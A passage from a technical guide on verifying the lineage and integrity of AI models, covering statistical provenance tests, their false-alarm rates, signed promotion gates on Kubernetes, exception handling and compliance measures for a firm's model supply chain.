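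| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models that shared only training data looked more alike than the parents and children did. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the averages were closer, at 0.35 and 0.33, but the order stayed the same. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, so the exact averages are unreliable. They still show that a high score can come from shared data, and a tester who treated 0.39 as proof of shared weights would have wrongly identified models that shared only data as parent and child.

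If the suspect model is available only through an interface, the tester can compare its answers with those of several other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. They send the suspect, the alleged parent and a set of control models the same random prompts. The controls should be good at the same tasks as the alleged parent but have no part in the suspect's ancestry.
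2. They record the first token each model produces. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which these tokens match.
3. For each control, they test the null hypothesis that the suspect is no more similar to the alleged parent than to that control.
4. They report a link only if they can reject the hypothesis for every control.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the alleged parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. If the true agreement rates were equal, this gap would be more than seven standard errors from zero, so chance is not a realistic explanation. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the method also uses stricter p-value thresholds. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 10, the next smallest no more than 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on.

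The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. If two companies independently train medical models on similar records and the controls are general chatbots, the medical models will look related however many prompts the tester sends. The test misses a real link if one of the controls is secretly a descendant of the alleged parent, because the suspect will resemble both. Across more than 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the links that Nikolić and colleagues reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real links.

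Some interfaces also return the probability of each token. Kim and Lee found in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* that one such probability per token was enough to screen for descendants of a known model without controlling the prompts. Across 182 model variants, related models ranked above unrelated ones 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model family. The method couldn't identify which descendant was running, and a hostile host could defeat it with hidden instructions. Kim and Lee recommend using this evidence for triage, "not as enforcement-grade proof".

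### Tell the parent from the child

Most similarity scores between two models are the same in both directions, so you can't tell from the score which model came first. Release dates help, but a company may train a model long before publishing it.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family, called a witness, to infer which of two models is the parent. For example, if the parent's weights are at the point (0, 0), fine-tuning on two different datasets might produce a child at (1, 0) and a witness at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the child, the directions to the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

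Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but separate fine-tuning runs still tend to go in nearly unrelated directions. In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, Witness Overlap picked the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% with all available witnesses averaged. The best earlier method that Li and colleagues tried scored 76.9%. Witness Overlap can fail when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when the two were fine-tuned in similar directions.

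Those results assume that the tester already knows the two models are parent and child. If they might be siblings, the method must first determine which relationship they have, and it averaged only 82.4% accuracy across the two kinds of pair. The answers used to score the method came from Hugging Face model cards and metadata, so some may be wrong.

The firm could use this test if a supplier claimed that the publisher's model was a copy of the supplier's. Another fine-tune of either model could serve as the witness.

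*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which model descends from which without seeing the weights, which would suit a firm whose contractor offers only an interface. Fine-tuning makes a model give higher probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. By comparing these increases across models, the researchers identified the right parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for random guesses in most of their test cases. They knew every fine-tuning task and had some of the training examples. A firm auditing its own contractor might have both, but an outsider usually wouldn't.

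### How many false alarms to expect

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is a free program that compares two models' architectures and, where needed, combines five measurements of their weights into a score from 0 to 1. Cisco tested it on 111 pairs of models and reports four errors, all involving extreme changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. This suggests that the program missed four related pairs and didn't wrongly link any unrelated ones.

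The published scores suggest that Cisco's toolkit raised at least one false alarm. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports a precision of 98.1%, meaning that 98.1% of the matches the kit reported were real. With no false alarms, precision would be 100%. Three missed relatives and one false alarm would fit both this figure and the four errors.

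Even the number of unrelated pairs is unclear. Cisco reports 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones. The kit found 94.6% of the related pairs, which fits 53 of 56 better than 52 of 55, but the published F1 score of 0.963 fits 55 related pairs better. One false alarm in 55 or 56 unrelated pairs is a rate of about 2%, but a test this small can't rule out a true rate of about 8%. If there had been no false alarms in 55 pairs, the true rate could still have been about 5%.

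The table applies the same calculation to the other tests, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

| Test | Related pairs found | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | 52 of 55, or 53 of 56 | 1 in 55 or 56 | 8% |
| modelDNA | 13 of 13 | 0 in 107 | 3% |
| Thakur and Khoury's score, small language models | 21 of 21 | 0 in 24 | 12% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' output test, rerun by Li and colleagues | 146 of 160 | 1 in 2,400 | 0.2% |

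These limits are optimistic because the same models appear in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The last row isn't directly comparable with the rest because Li and colleagues tested each model against the base models of 15 other families, which are easier to tell apart than models built to the same design. Cisco also seems to have used its 111 test pairs to decide how much each measurement should count, which would make its result look better than it should.

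False alarms matter most in a scan, where the user compares one model with a whole catalogue. Cisco's kit came with fingerprints of about 150 base models. If 1% of unrelated pairs produced a false match, a scan of a model with no relatives in the catalogue would give

*150 × 0.01 = 1.5 false matches on average*

and, if the errors were independent, a 78% chance of at least one. By default, a scan also lists anything that scores 0.50 or more, while Cisco measured its error rates at 0.70. A scan is a good way to find candidates, but each one needs a closer comparison before anyone relies on it.

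Users of the kit should also check how it reached a match. According to its documentation, a sufficiently close match in architecture counts as a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights. This conflicts with Cisco's own rule that shared architecture isn't evidence of ancestry. The architecture check probably compares finer details too, because Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, two independently trained models with the same basic design. One of the kit's five weight measurements is the cosine similarity of normalisation weights, the measure that misled Solar Open's critic. The kit's separate identity score is safer to use because it combines all five weight measurements and ignores architecture.

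### What distillation leaves undetected

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. If the student starts from fresh random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's, so comparing their weights can't be expected to reveal the link. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students scored 0.002 against their teachers on average, and independent models scored 0.003.

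Behavioural tests may pick up some of the teacher's influence. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen family, using Cisco's kit to test the weights and another company's method to test behaviour. Some Nemotron models were built on Qwen's weights, and others on weights NVIDIA trained itself. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its closest neighbours in a catalogue were Qwen models.

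| | Qwen's share of the catalogue | Qwen's share of neighbours, Nemotron built on Qwen | Qwen's share of neighbours, Nemotron built on NVIDIA's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weights | 12.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |
| By behaviour | 14.9% | 28.1% | 20.4% |

The models that NVIDIA built on its own base were somewhat closer to Qwen than the catalogue average in behaviour, but no closer in weights. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, but so could similar training data from elsewhere. Each catalogue had only about ten of these NVIDIA models.

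People also disagree about whether a distilled model counts as a descendant. Cisco includes formal distillation in its definition of ancestry, while Thakur and Khoury label student and teacher as unrelated. Anyone claiming that a model is "not derived from Y" therefore needs to specify whether that includes distillation. The firm's register should have one row for the weights a training run started from and another for any models whose answers went into the training data. Weight tests can provide evidence for the first row, but the second depends almost entirely on training records.

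### What to establish before accusing anyone

A publisher can lose customers over a false accusation, and the accuser can be sued. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another lineage test, warns that the test's scores should never be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. Cisco asks for at least one of three kinds of evidence before it declares two models related: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the checkpoints, or a respected outside analysis. When the evidence is unclear, it labels the models independent.

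The firm can prepare a case in this order:

1. Save both models and record their digests, because either publisher may replace the files once the dispute becomes public.
2. Choose the test and the threshold before looking at the result. Run the same test on unrelated models with the same architecture, and keep all the scores.
3. Repeat the comparison with a test that uses a different kind of evidence, such as outputs after weights.
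4. Look for innocent explanations, including a common ancestor, shared training data, descent in the opposite direction and a private licence.
5. Ask the publisher for its training records and early checkpoints, and give it time to reply.
6. Have someone with no stake in the dispute rerun the analysis.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter its weights to weaken some of these tests, so a low score doesn't rule out concealment either. The register should record only what the evidence supports.

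| Evidence | What the register can say |
|---|---|
| One high score | Possible link, under review |
| Several tests far outside the range for unrelated models | The weights are statistically consistent with derivation from Y |
| Layers identical to Y's that no common ancestor explains, or the publisher's confirmation | Shares weights with Y, or derived from Y if the direction is known |
| Any of the above, for a publisher that never named a base | Undisclosed base model |
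| Proof of derivation, an explicit claim to the contrary, and evidence that the publisher knew it was false | Forged claim |

The wording in the second row is close to what modelDNA prints with its results. The fourth row describes Composer 2 before Cursor confirmed its base. The last row would require evidence such as an internal message, or a training configuration that names the base the publisher denied using.

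Cisco's rule of assuming independence when in doubt suits accusations, but it would be a poor rule for safety. Nikolić and colleagues point out that missing a real descendant is also harmful. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, and one of the firm's models might descend from it. A single high score would be enough reason for the firm to stop using its model while it investigates, though far too little evidence to accuse the model's publisher of lying.

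## Apply the same checks at every hand-over between teams

The firm had to look for its model's ancestry in the weights because the training team started training before anyone was recording runs. Gaps like this are common when four teams handle the same model. The platform team may download models with a script that records digests, while a training engineer fetches an adapter directly from Hugging Face into a notebook. The data team's tools may be able to hash a dataset but not verify a model's signature, and the product team has a launch date to meet. Anyone who finds a file in the firm's storage may assume that another team has checked it.

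Suppose each of the four hand-overs checks 90% of artifacts and misses the rest at random. The share that gets all four checks is

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66*

or 66%. In practice the misses are unlikely to be random. If the same rushed projects skip every check, the share could be as high as 90%, and if each team misses different artifacts, it could be as low as 60%. An artifact that gets three of the checks may still be unsafe, because one check can't replace another. Repeating the conversion just before deployment, for example, can't show that the platform team downloaded the right model. Gan and Ghodsi want integrity checks at every step for a similar reason, since attackers can tamper with models and datasets at different stages.

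### The promotion gate

Tan and colleagues propose putting a promotion gate in front of training, fine-tuning and deployment. The gate takes in an artifact together with the training and release claims about it, and then works through four steps:

1. It checks that the claims are in the right format and that the artifact's own format can't run code on loading.
2. It verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto attestations.
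3. It scans the artifact's packages and files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use warnings from the firm's monitoring tools, such as an unexpected network connection.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and stores a machine-readable record of the decision. Because these checks can miss a backdoor, the design also limits the permissions, network access and file access of allowed models.

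In the paper's one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code, and the gate quarantines it. The stored record lists the missing claims, the scan results and possible remedies, such as repackaging the model in a safe format or supplying a signature. If the firm then loads the model on an isolated machine and sees suspicious behaviour, the decision changes to a block. Repackaging removes the dangerous code but can't replace a signature, because it gives no evidence of who published the weights.

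Verifying signatures only where they exist has a weakness too. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls a model's storage can delete its signature. The tampered model then looks like one whose publisher never signs, and a busy reviewer might release it from quarantine. The firm's policy should therefore list the publishers that do sign.

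Tan and colleagues' proposal is a four-page position paper with a planned evaluation and no results yet. They intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They will count an attack step as covered if at least one rule fires. A gate that flagged everything would score perfectly on that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless artifacts will be just as important.

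### One policy for four hand-overs

CoSAI argues that the recipient of an artifact should decide which trust policies to enforce, partly because this makes it easier to react to an attack. The firm can record its decisions in one policy file that every gate reads. As before, A is the digest of the download, B of the dataset, C of the fine-tuned model and D of the 4 GB file.

| Hand-over | Required evidence | Accepted signers | Outcome if the evidence falls short |
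|---|---|---|---|
| Intake of the model | The publisher's link to the account, digest A, a clean scan and no unreviewed code | The publisher, if it signs its releases | Quarantine if the link or an expected signature is missing; block if a digest or signature doesn't match |
| Intake of the dataset | Digest B in the contract, and the licence text for every source | The data seller, or the data team on receipt | Quarantine if a licence is missing; block if the digest differs from the contract's |
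| Fine-tuning | Intake approvals for A and B | The intake gate | Quarantine an input with no approval; block an input that failed intake |
| Conversion | A training record that names A, B and C and shows a successful run | The training service | Quarantine if the record or its signature is missing; block if the run failed or used other inputs |
| Deployment | A conversion record that leads from C to D, and test results for D | The training service for the conversion, the product team for the tests | Quarantine if either is missing; block if the file's digest isn't D |

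According to the table, teams should quarantine artifacts with missing evidence because somebody may still be able to supply it. They should block artifacts with contradictory evidence because either the file or the record must be wrong.

The gates also need to check that the model is the expected one. The training service signs every model it produces, so last month's fine-tune would pass a check of the signer alone. Kliukovkin describes how an attacker could exploit this by substituting an older signed model, and recommends that the policy also give the model's name and, where possible, its version. For training records, the firm can borrow SLSA's advice that verifiers reject any build setting they don't recognise. An unexpected setting could change what a run does even if all the expected ones are correct.

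Suppose a model arrives with complete evidence. The publisher's website links to the account, and a valid signature covers the files with digest A. The seller's dataset matches digest B in the contract and comes with its licences. Both pass intake. An engineer then submits a fine-tuning job that lists A and B, and the gate finds both approvals and starts the job. The training service signs a record that the run produced C from A and B, and the conversion gate accepts that record. The service converts C to D and records that too. The product team tests D, and the deployment gate allows it.

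Now suppose an engineer trained the model in a notebook. The model may be just as good, but its record has no signature from the training service, so the conversion gate quarantines the model. The platform team shouldn't fix this by signing the weights itself, because that signature would show only which file the team received that day. If the service ran the job but crashed before signing, it can sign its stored record. Otherwise, the training team has to repeat the run through the service, and the new model will need its own digest C and new tests.

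### Where to put the gates

The firm could enforce its policy in four places.

| Enforcement point | What it does well | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal registry | Checks each artifact once for every team | Changes made inside the registry or after download |
| Training job launcher | Hashes the inputs just before the run | Jobs that engineers start by hand |
| Release pipeline | Sees the full set of records before release | Models that a team deploys without the pipeline |
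| Kubernetes admission controller | Examines each request to start a service | Models that the service downloads later |

A single registry is the best place to start, because all the teams benefit from each check. SLSA recommends checking at upload whenever possible, but warns that this can't detect a compromise of the registry itself or tampering on the way to the user. The training launcher and the deployment gate should therefore hash the files again.

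A guest post that SLSA (2025) published describes a release pipeline with checks before and after the build. Its example is Fritoto, a joke program that records whether software was built on a Friday. The pipeline checks the source code's history, the container image that will do the building, and then the test results and a scan for known vulnerabilities. It builds the program only if all of these pass, and checks the finished files before publishing them. The pipeline fetches its policy from outside the job so the job can't change the rules it is checked against.

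The Fritoto policy also has a check that its makers switched off. The check was meant to confirm which version of the source code had produced the building image, but the image's attestation didn't contain that information. Switching it off was reasonable for a demonstration, but in a firm, whoever reviews the gate should look for disabled checks, since a "passed" result doesn't reveal them.

Many firms run their services on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts containers across a group of machines called a cluster. An admission controller checks each request to create or change something in the cluster and can refuse it. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the controllers that firms add should typically respond in milliseconds, which is too little time to hash a 4 GB file.

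Sigstore's model-validation operator avoids this by adding a separate container to check the model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that the operator intercepts requests to start a pod, a group of containers that run together. The added container runs first and verifies the model's signature against the expected signer. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

The announcement describes the operator as alpha software. The operator checks only pods that carry a particular label at creation, so if a team forgets the label, the pod is not checked. To prevent this, the platform team can add an admission rule that rejects unlabelled pods in any namespace (a section of the cluster) that serves models. The operator also supports only one verification policy per namespace, so models with different signers may need separate namespaces.

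How a model reaches the cluster determines whether an admission controller can verify it. If the firm packages the model as a container image that Kubernetes fetches, the request can include the image's digest, which the controller can compare with the approved one. More often, according to Kliukovkin, a helper container downloads the model from cloud storage or Hugging Face after admission. The controller then receives only an address. It could look up the files there, but someone might replace them before the download, so the helper has to do the check.

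### How much delay the checks add

In a July 2026 study, the independent engineer Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to deliver and hash models of 2, 14 and 140 GB, roughly the sizes of 16-bit models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. The tests ran on one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory, with the model storage on the same machine to rule out network delays. The hashing results are medians.

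| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the total time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added nearly 20 minutes for the largest model, because the 140 GB file didn't fit in memory and the machine had to read it from disk again. Reading it took about 18 minutes at the disk's limit of 125 MiB per second, so a faster disk would shorten the delay. The firm's 16 GB model would fit in memory on a similar machine, so a separate check would probably take around 15 seconds. The 2 GB downloads were too quick to give reliable percentages.

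The study also compared delivering the model as a container image with downloading it from cloud storage. Once a server had fetched the 140 GB model as a container image, another copy of the service was ready in 11.7 seconds. With cloud storage, the server downloaded the model again each time, which took 40.7 minutes. The first start was slower with the container image, at about 76 minutes compared with 39. If a service often restarts on the same machines, the firm can therefore save time by using container images, which an admission controller can also check.

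These times come from a single machine and don't include loading a real language model onto graphics processors. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to verify a signature, which should depend little on the model's size. KServe has accepted Kliukovkin's method for delivering models as container images, but the design for checking digests and signatures was still a proposal. Kliukovkin has an interest in both the method and the proposal, though the test code and data are public.

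### Let later teams rely on one full check

The product team can hash the 4 GB file quickly, but reviewing the data seller's licences and the training script again would take much longer, and the team may not have access to them. Instead, the gate that did the full check can sign a verification summary, a short attestation that a particular artifact passed a particular policy. SLSA's format includes the artifact's digest, the verifier, the policy and the result, and can list the digests of the evidence. The summary can also show a customer that a check took place without revealing a confidential supplier.

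A team that receives a summary has to make seven checks of its own:

1. The signature is valid under a key that the team already trusts.
2. The digest in the summary matches the artifact.
3. The document is a verification summary in the expected format.
4. The key belongs to the verifier that the summary names.
5. The summary is for the intended resource, such as the customer service and not an internal test.
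6. The result is "passed".
7. The summary lists the level of assurance that the team requires.

These checks are quick, but looking for the word "passed" isn't enough. In the Fritoto example, the summary for the finished program shows a pass at SLSA level 2, although its source code and the image used to build it both reached level 3. A user who needed level 3 for the program itself would have to reject it. If the firm didn't check the intended resource, somebody could use an approval for an internal trial to release the same model to customers.

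SLSA's levels describe how people build and manage software, so they don't cover dataset licences or model tests. The summary format lets a firm define its own values for these. The date of the check has been optional since version 1.1, but the firm should require it, because a signed summary won't change if a licence expires or researchers later find a backdoor. The deployment gate could refuse summaries more than a few months old.

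Requiring a summary from each earlier gate also lets the deployment gate stop any model that missed a check. If each gate checks 90% of artifacts, as assumed earlier, only the 10% that avoid the deployment gate could go live without all four checks, compared with 34% when summaries aren't required.

Several teams now depend on one verifier, and SLSA warns that a summary doesn't protect against a compromised verifier, such as one run by a malicious insider. An attacker with the intake gate's signing key could approve any file, and the later gates would accept the approval. The firm can limit the damage by giving each gate its own key and accepting that key only for that gate's summaries. It should also keep the original evidence and have another team repeat the full check on a random sample, using separate machines.

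### When the checker is down

If a checker crashes or loses its connection to the keys it needs, the firm has to choose between stopping everything and letting artifacts through unchecked. Even a checker that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year.

Kliukovkin's proposed design prevents the service from starting if any error occurs, including a missing signature file or a crashed checker. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the check by breaking it. The design also gives someone who controls the storage an easy way to stop services from starting, but Kliukovkin considers that the better risk to take.

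Kubernetes has a setting for this choice. `Fail`, the default, refuses requests while an admission controller is unavailable, and `Ignore` lets them through. For controllers that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends `Ignore`, with a second controller that checks the final result. Sigstore's operator would need that second check, because if the operator were down under `Ignore`, the pod would start without the container that verifies the model. An admission rule that rejects pods without this container would prevent that.

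For the firm, stopping is the better choice at intake, fine-tuning and conversion, where a delay of a few hours rarely matters. Stopping is harder at deployment because, although running pods would continue, Kubernetes couldn't replace one that failed or add more at a busy time. The firm can avoid most of this problem by keeping a local list of the digests that have passed. A server could then hash its file and start if the digest is on the list, while new models would wait until the checker is working again. Kliukovkin also recommends tying stored results to digests and never to addresses.

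The checker can also prevent its own recovery. If it has to approve every new pod and its machine fails, nothing can approve its replacement. The Kubernetes documentation advises exempting the checker's namespace and running several copies, so that the others keep working if one fails.

### Ways around the gates

An approved container can include code that downloads a model from Hugging Face at startup, after the admission controller has checked the container. As with training jobs, the firm can prevent this by restricting network access so that serving machines can download models only from the internal registry.

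Caches are harder to control. A server may still hold a model it downloaded before the gates existed, and software that looks up cached models by name may load that copy instead of the approved one. Looking models up by digest avoids this. A cached file can also change after its check. Kliukovkin notes that another container in the same pod might be able to modify it, and that Kubernetes doesn't repeat the check if only the main container restarts. Mounting the files as read-only in every container would reduce this risk.

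Administrators and anyone else with sufficient permission can delete the admission rules, because they are ordinary objects in the cluster, and the rules don't take effect until someone creates them after the cluster starts (Kubernetes, 2026). An alpha feature in Kubernetes 1.36 loads rules from files on disk before the cluster accepts any requests, and these rules can also stop people from deleting the ordinary ones. The firm would still have to control who can edit the files. Each of the cluster's control servers keeps its own copy, so the firm should also check that the copies match.

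Some models will probably still get around the gates, so the firm should also look for them in its running services. Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, includes a program that watches for models served through KServe and adds them to the internal registry. The platform team can compare these entries with the gates' approvals every day and investigate any model that wasn't approved. The program would miss a model running in an ordinary container without KServe, so the team would need another way to find those.

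### From warnings to blocks

Enforcing the whole policy on the first day would probably block most of the firm's own models, because nearly every row in its first register was missing evidence. A gradual start gives teams time to find the evidence or repeat the work.

| Stage | Missing evidence | Contradictory evidence | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Allow and log | Allow and log | The gate has handled every type of artifact without errors |
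| 2. Warn | Allow and warn the team | Block | Every live model has its evidence or an approved exception |
| 3. Enforce | Quarantine | Block | – |

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), on a system that controls a company's use of language models, calls the first stage "shadow mode" and uses it for new controls before they block anything. The firm can start blocking on contradictory evidence earlier than on missing evidence, because a mismatched digest always needs an explanation, while most missing records are probably old gaps. Kliukovkin stresses that a gate in warning mode provides no protection and that the firm should set a date for warning mode to end.

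The firm can move teams in stages. Kubernetes suggests trying a new controller in a test namespace before extending it to others. Kliukovkin's design lets each namespace have its own setting. Only a cluster administrator can change that setting, so a team with a deadline can't switch itself back to warnings.

Before the gate starts blocking, the platform team should add to its two faulty test models until each rule has an artifact that breaks it. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, found that 75 of a verifier's 112 refusal checks could be removed without any test failing.

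Conversion and deployment are the best places to start enforcing the policy, because the firm's own services produce the evidence checked there. Enforcing it at intake will take longer because it depends on publishers and data sellers, some of whom may never provide what the policy requires.

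## Assign responsibility, handle exceptions and act on false claims

When a gate quarantines a model, someone has to decide whether to release it. If nobody has that job, the decision tends to fall to whoever needs the model most. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that AI systems involve so many parties that it is hard to say who is responsible when something fails. The firm can settle this in advance by naming the responsible people in its register.

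| Claim | Who makes it | Who checks it | Who may override the gate | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher released this download | Publisher | Platform team | Security lead | Head of the platform team |
| The firm may train on the dataset | Data seller | Data team | Legal counsel | Head of the data team |
| Fine-tuning used only the approved inputs | Training team | Platform team for the model, data team for the dataset | Security lead | Head of the training team |
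| The 4 GB file is a conversion of the fine-tuned model | Platform team | Training team | Security lead | Head of the platform team |
| The service runs on the publisher's model, fine-tuned on licensed data | Product team | Legal counsel | Nobody | Head of the product team |

The last column names one person per claim because, when a whole team is responsible, each member can assume that a colleague has checked. The last row has no override because an exception can let a model run without evidence but can't make a statement to customers true, so the product team has to change the statement if the evidence is missing.

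The right division of work depends on the firm. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for security in machine-learning teams, makes data engineers responsible for handling data securely and has another engineer coordinate the specialists. In a small firm one person may do several of these jobs, but nobody should check their own claim or exempt it from checks.

### Exceptions

Even careful suppliers sometimes fail to provide evidence. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software registries, looked at 188 packages whose stable releases had at some point carried provenance or an attestation. Nineteen of them (10.1%) later had a stable release without it. A strict gate would have blocked those releases whether or not anything was wrong with them.

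Badly written rules create far more work. The same study tested a rule that raises an alert when a package's signing identity changes. Many packages include the version tag in that identity, so it changes with each release. When the rule checked the full identity, it raised alerts for 83.7% of the PyPI packages tested. Accepting any version tag cut this to 14.0%. A firm that gets alerts for most packages should fix the rule instead of granting hundreds of exceptions.

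Suppose the product team has promised customers a launch on Friday, but the training team made the model in a notebook, so it has no signed training record. Repeating the run through the training service would take until Tuesday. An exception would benefit the product team immediately, while customers and the firm's lawyers would bear many of the consequences if the model turned out to have the wrong base. Even an honest product team is likely to underestimate that risk. The security lead has less to gain from the launch and sees requests from every team, so they will notice if this is the third notebook model this month.

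The team that wants the exception should write the request, because it knows the model best. The gate should then reject any approval from the requester or the requester's own team. For the notebook model, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Digests of the fine-tuned model and the 4 GB file |
| Missing claim | No signed record of the base model or dataset |
| Reason | A run through the training service would delay the launch by four days |
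| Limits | 200 invited customers, and no statement to them about the base model or training data |
| Expiry date | 14 days after approval |
| Compensating controls | The platform team compares the weights with the download's, the product team reruns its safety tests, and the service has no internet access |
| Plan | The training team repeats the run through the service within seven days |
| People | The requester and the approver, by name |

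A compensating control has to address the risk left by the missing evidence. A malware scan wouldn't do this, because it gives no evidence about the base model or the dataset. The weight comparison gives some evidence of the base model but none about the dataset, so the firm can't yet tell customers what data it used.

The firm should also schedule a shutdown for the expiry date, because the deployment gate checks a model only when it starts and a running service would otherwise carry on after day 14. If the team wants more time, a more senior person should hear why the plan failed and then decide whether to grant it.

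Exceptions are only for missing evidence, so the approver can't release a file whose digest contradicts its record. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each organisation write its own rules on which risks it will accept, for both commercial and open-weight models. Those rules are easier to agree on before a launch depends on them.

### Why companies sign software but don't check signatures

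Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. All 18 said they signed their final products. Only two, both from the same organisation, said they verified the build's signature before deployment, and only three said they verified signatures on software from outside.

One interviewee said of a team that signs its code changes, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Four people described signing mainly as a way to meet a requirement. Another knew of no customers who verified the signatures on the company's container images. Many saw little value in an open-source developer's signature because they didn't know the developer, and relied on code reviews, scans or internal copies instead. Only one interviewee reported a security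 failure that changed how the team signed software.

The sample probably makes companies look more careful than they are. The researchers recruited first from the organising committee of a cloud-computing conference, and everyone they interviewed worked for a company with security products or on a security team.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about Sigstore with 17 practitioners from 13 organisations. Their roles and years of experience almost exactly match those in the earlier study, so this is probably a second analysis of the same interviews and not independent confirmation. Eight participants praised Sigstore's ease of use, but only two had managed to set up a private instance, so a firm that wants one should allow time for the work.

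For *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), Kalu, Tran and colleagues collected about 3,900 public discussions from the developers' sites of five signing systems and classed 2,965 as being about usability. Policy and configuration accounted for 14.8% of the places where users had trouble, second to command-line tools at 19.4%. In one case, verification failed without showing the user which rule the signature had broken. The percentages are rough because a language model did most of the classification, and its labels for where a problem lay often differed from those of human coders. They also don't show how often users have trouble, since people rarely post about a check that worked.

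There appears to be no similar study of signing in machine-learning teams. Jiang, Synovic and Hyatt (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, who complained of missing information and of models that performed worse than advertised, but the interviews weren't about signing. Other evidence suggests that the gap between signing and checking exists for models too:

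- NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but Kliukovkin reports that checking them on the way to a running service is still a manual job.
- Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that use models flagged as unsafe. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a provenance check. Some projects may check models elsewhere, such as in an internal registry, and people who use flagged models may be less careful than most.
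- *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI agents made to release or build automation. Only 23 mentioned a signature verifier, although none of those removed or weakened a check.
- In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), assistants looked up the evidence in 1.0% of 192 trials with a signed release and 2.1% of 192 trials with an attestation.

The incentives probably carry over from software to models. Engineers get a green tick for signing a model, but checking a signature usually brings them a delay and no visible benefit. Some of the difficulties may be smaller for models, because a firm deploys far fewer models than software packages and can spend longer on each. Even so, teams should not rely on engineers or their AI assistants to remember the check. The gate should run it automatically and, if it fails, show the team which claim failed and who can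 supply the evidence.

### Measure whether teams follow the policy

The firm needs a few numbers to tell whether its gates are working. Suppose it has 40 models in use and each needs eight verified claims. Of the 40 models, 31 have all eight claims verified, six are running under exceptions, each missing one claim, and three never went through a gate and have no verified claims.

| Measure | Result | How it could mislead |
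|---|---|---|
| Running models with every required claim verified | 31 of 40 (78%) | Counting only models that went through a gate gives 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Open exceptions | Six, the oldest 95 days old | The oldest looks new if each renewal restarts the count |
| Time in quarantine | Eight models released within two days, two still waiting after 40 | An average of released models leaves out the two that are stuck |

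The first measure should come from the daily search of running services rather than the gates' own logs. It should count the models that have every required claim verified, rather than counting individual claims. The firm has verified 290 of its 320 required claims, or 91%, but a model with one unverified claim can still have the wrong base model. Models with exceptions count as unverified, even when the exception is justified.

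Long waits in quarantine encourage teams to avoid the gate, so the firm should find out what the two stuck models lack. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often teams need exceptions and what share of quarantine records include instructions for fixing the problem, and both measures would help here. A fall in quarantine time isn't always an improvement, because reviewers may have started to approve everything.

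### Run drills with harmless artifacts

The firm can test for that by submitting harmless artifacts with false claims and counting how many get through. The faulty test models described earlier test the gate's software. Drills also test the people who review quarantined models and approve exceptions. Someone outside the teams under test could prepare:

- a small approved model with a training record that names the wrong base
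- last month's model under this month's name, with its genuine signature
- a dataset whose licence text covers only some of its sources
- an urgent exception request with a plausible reason but no expiry date

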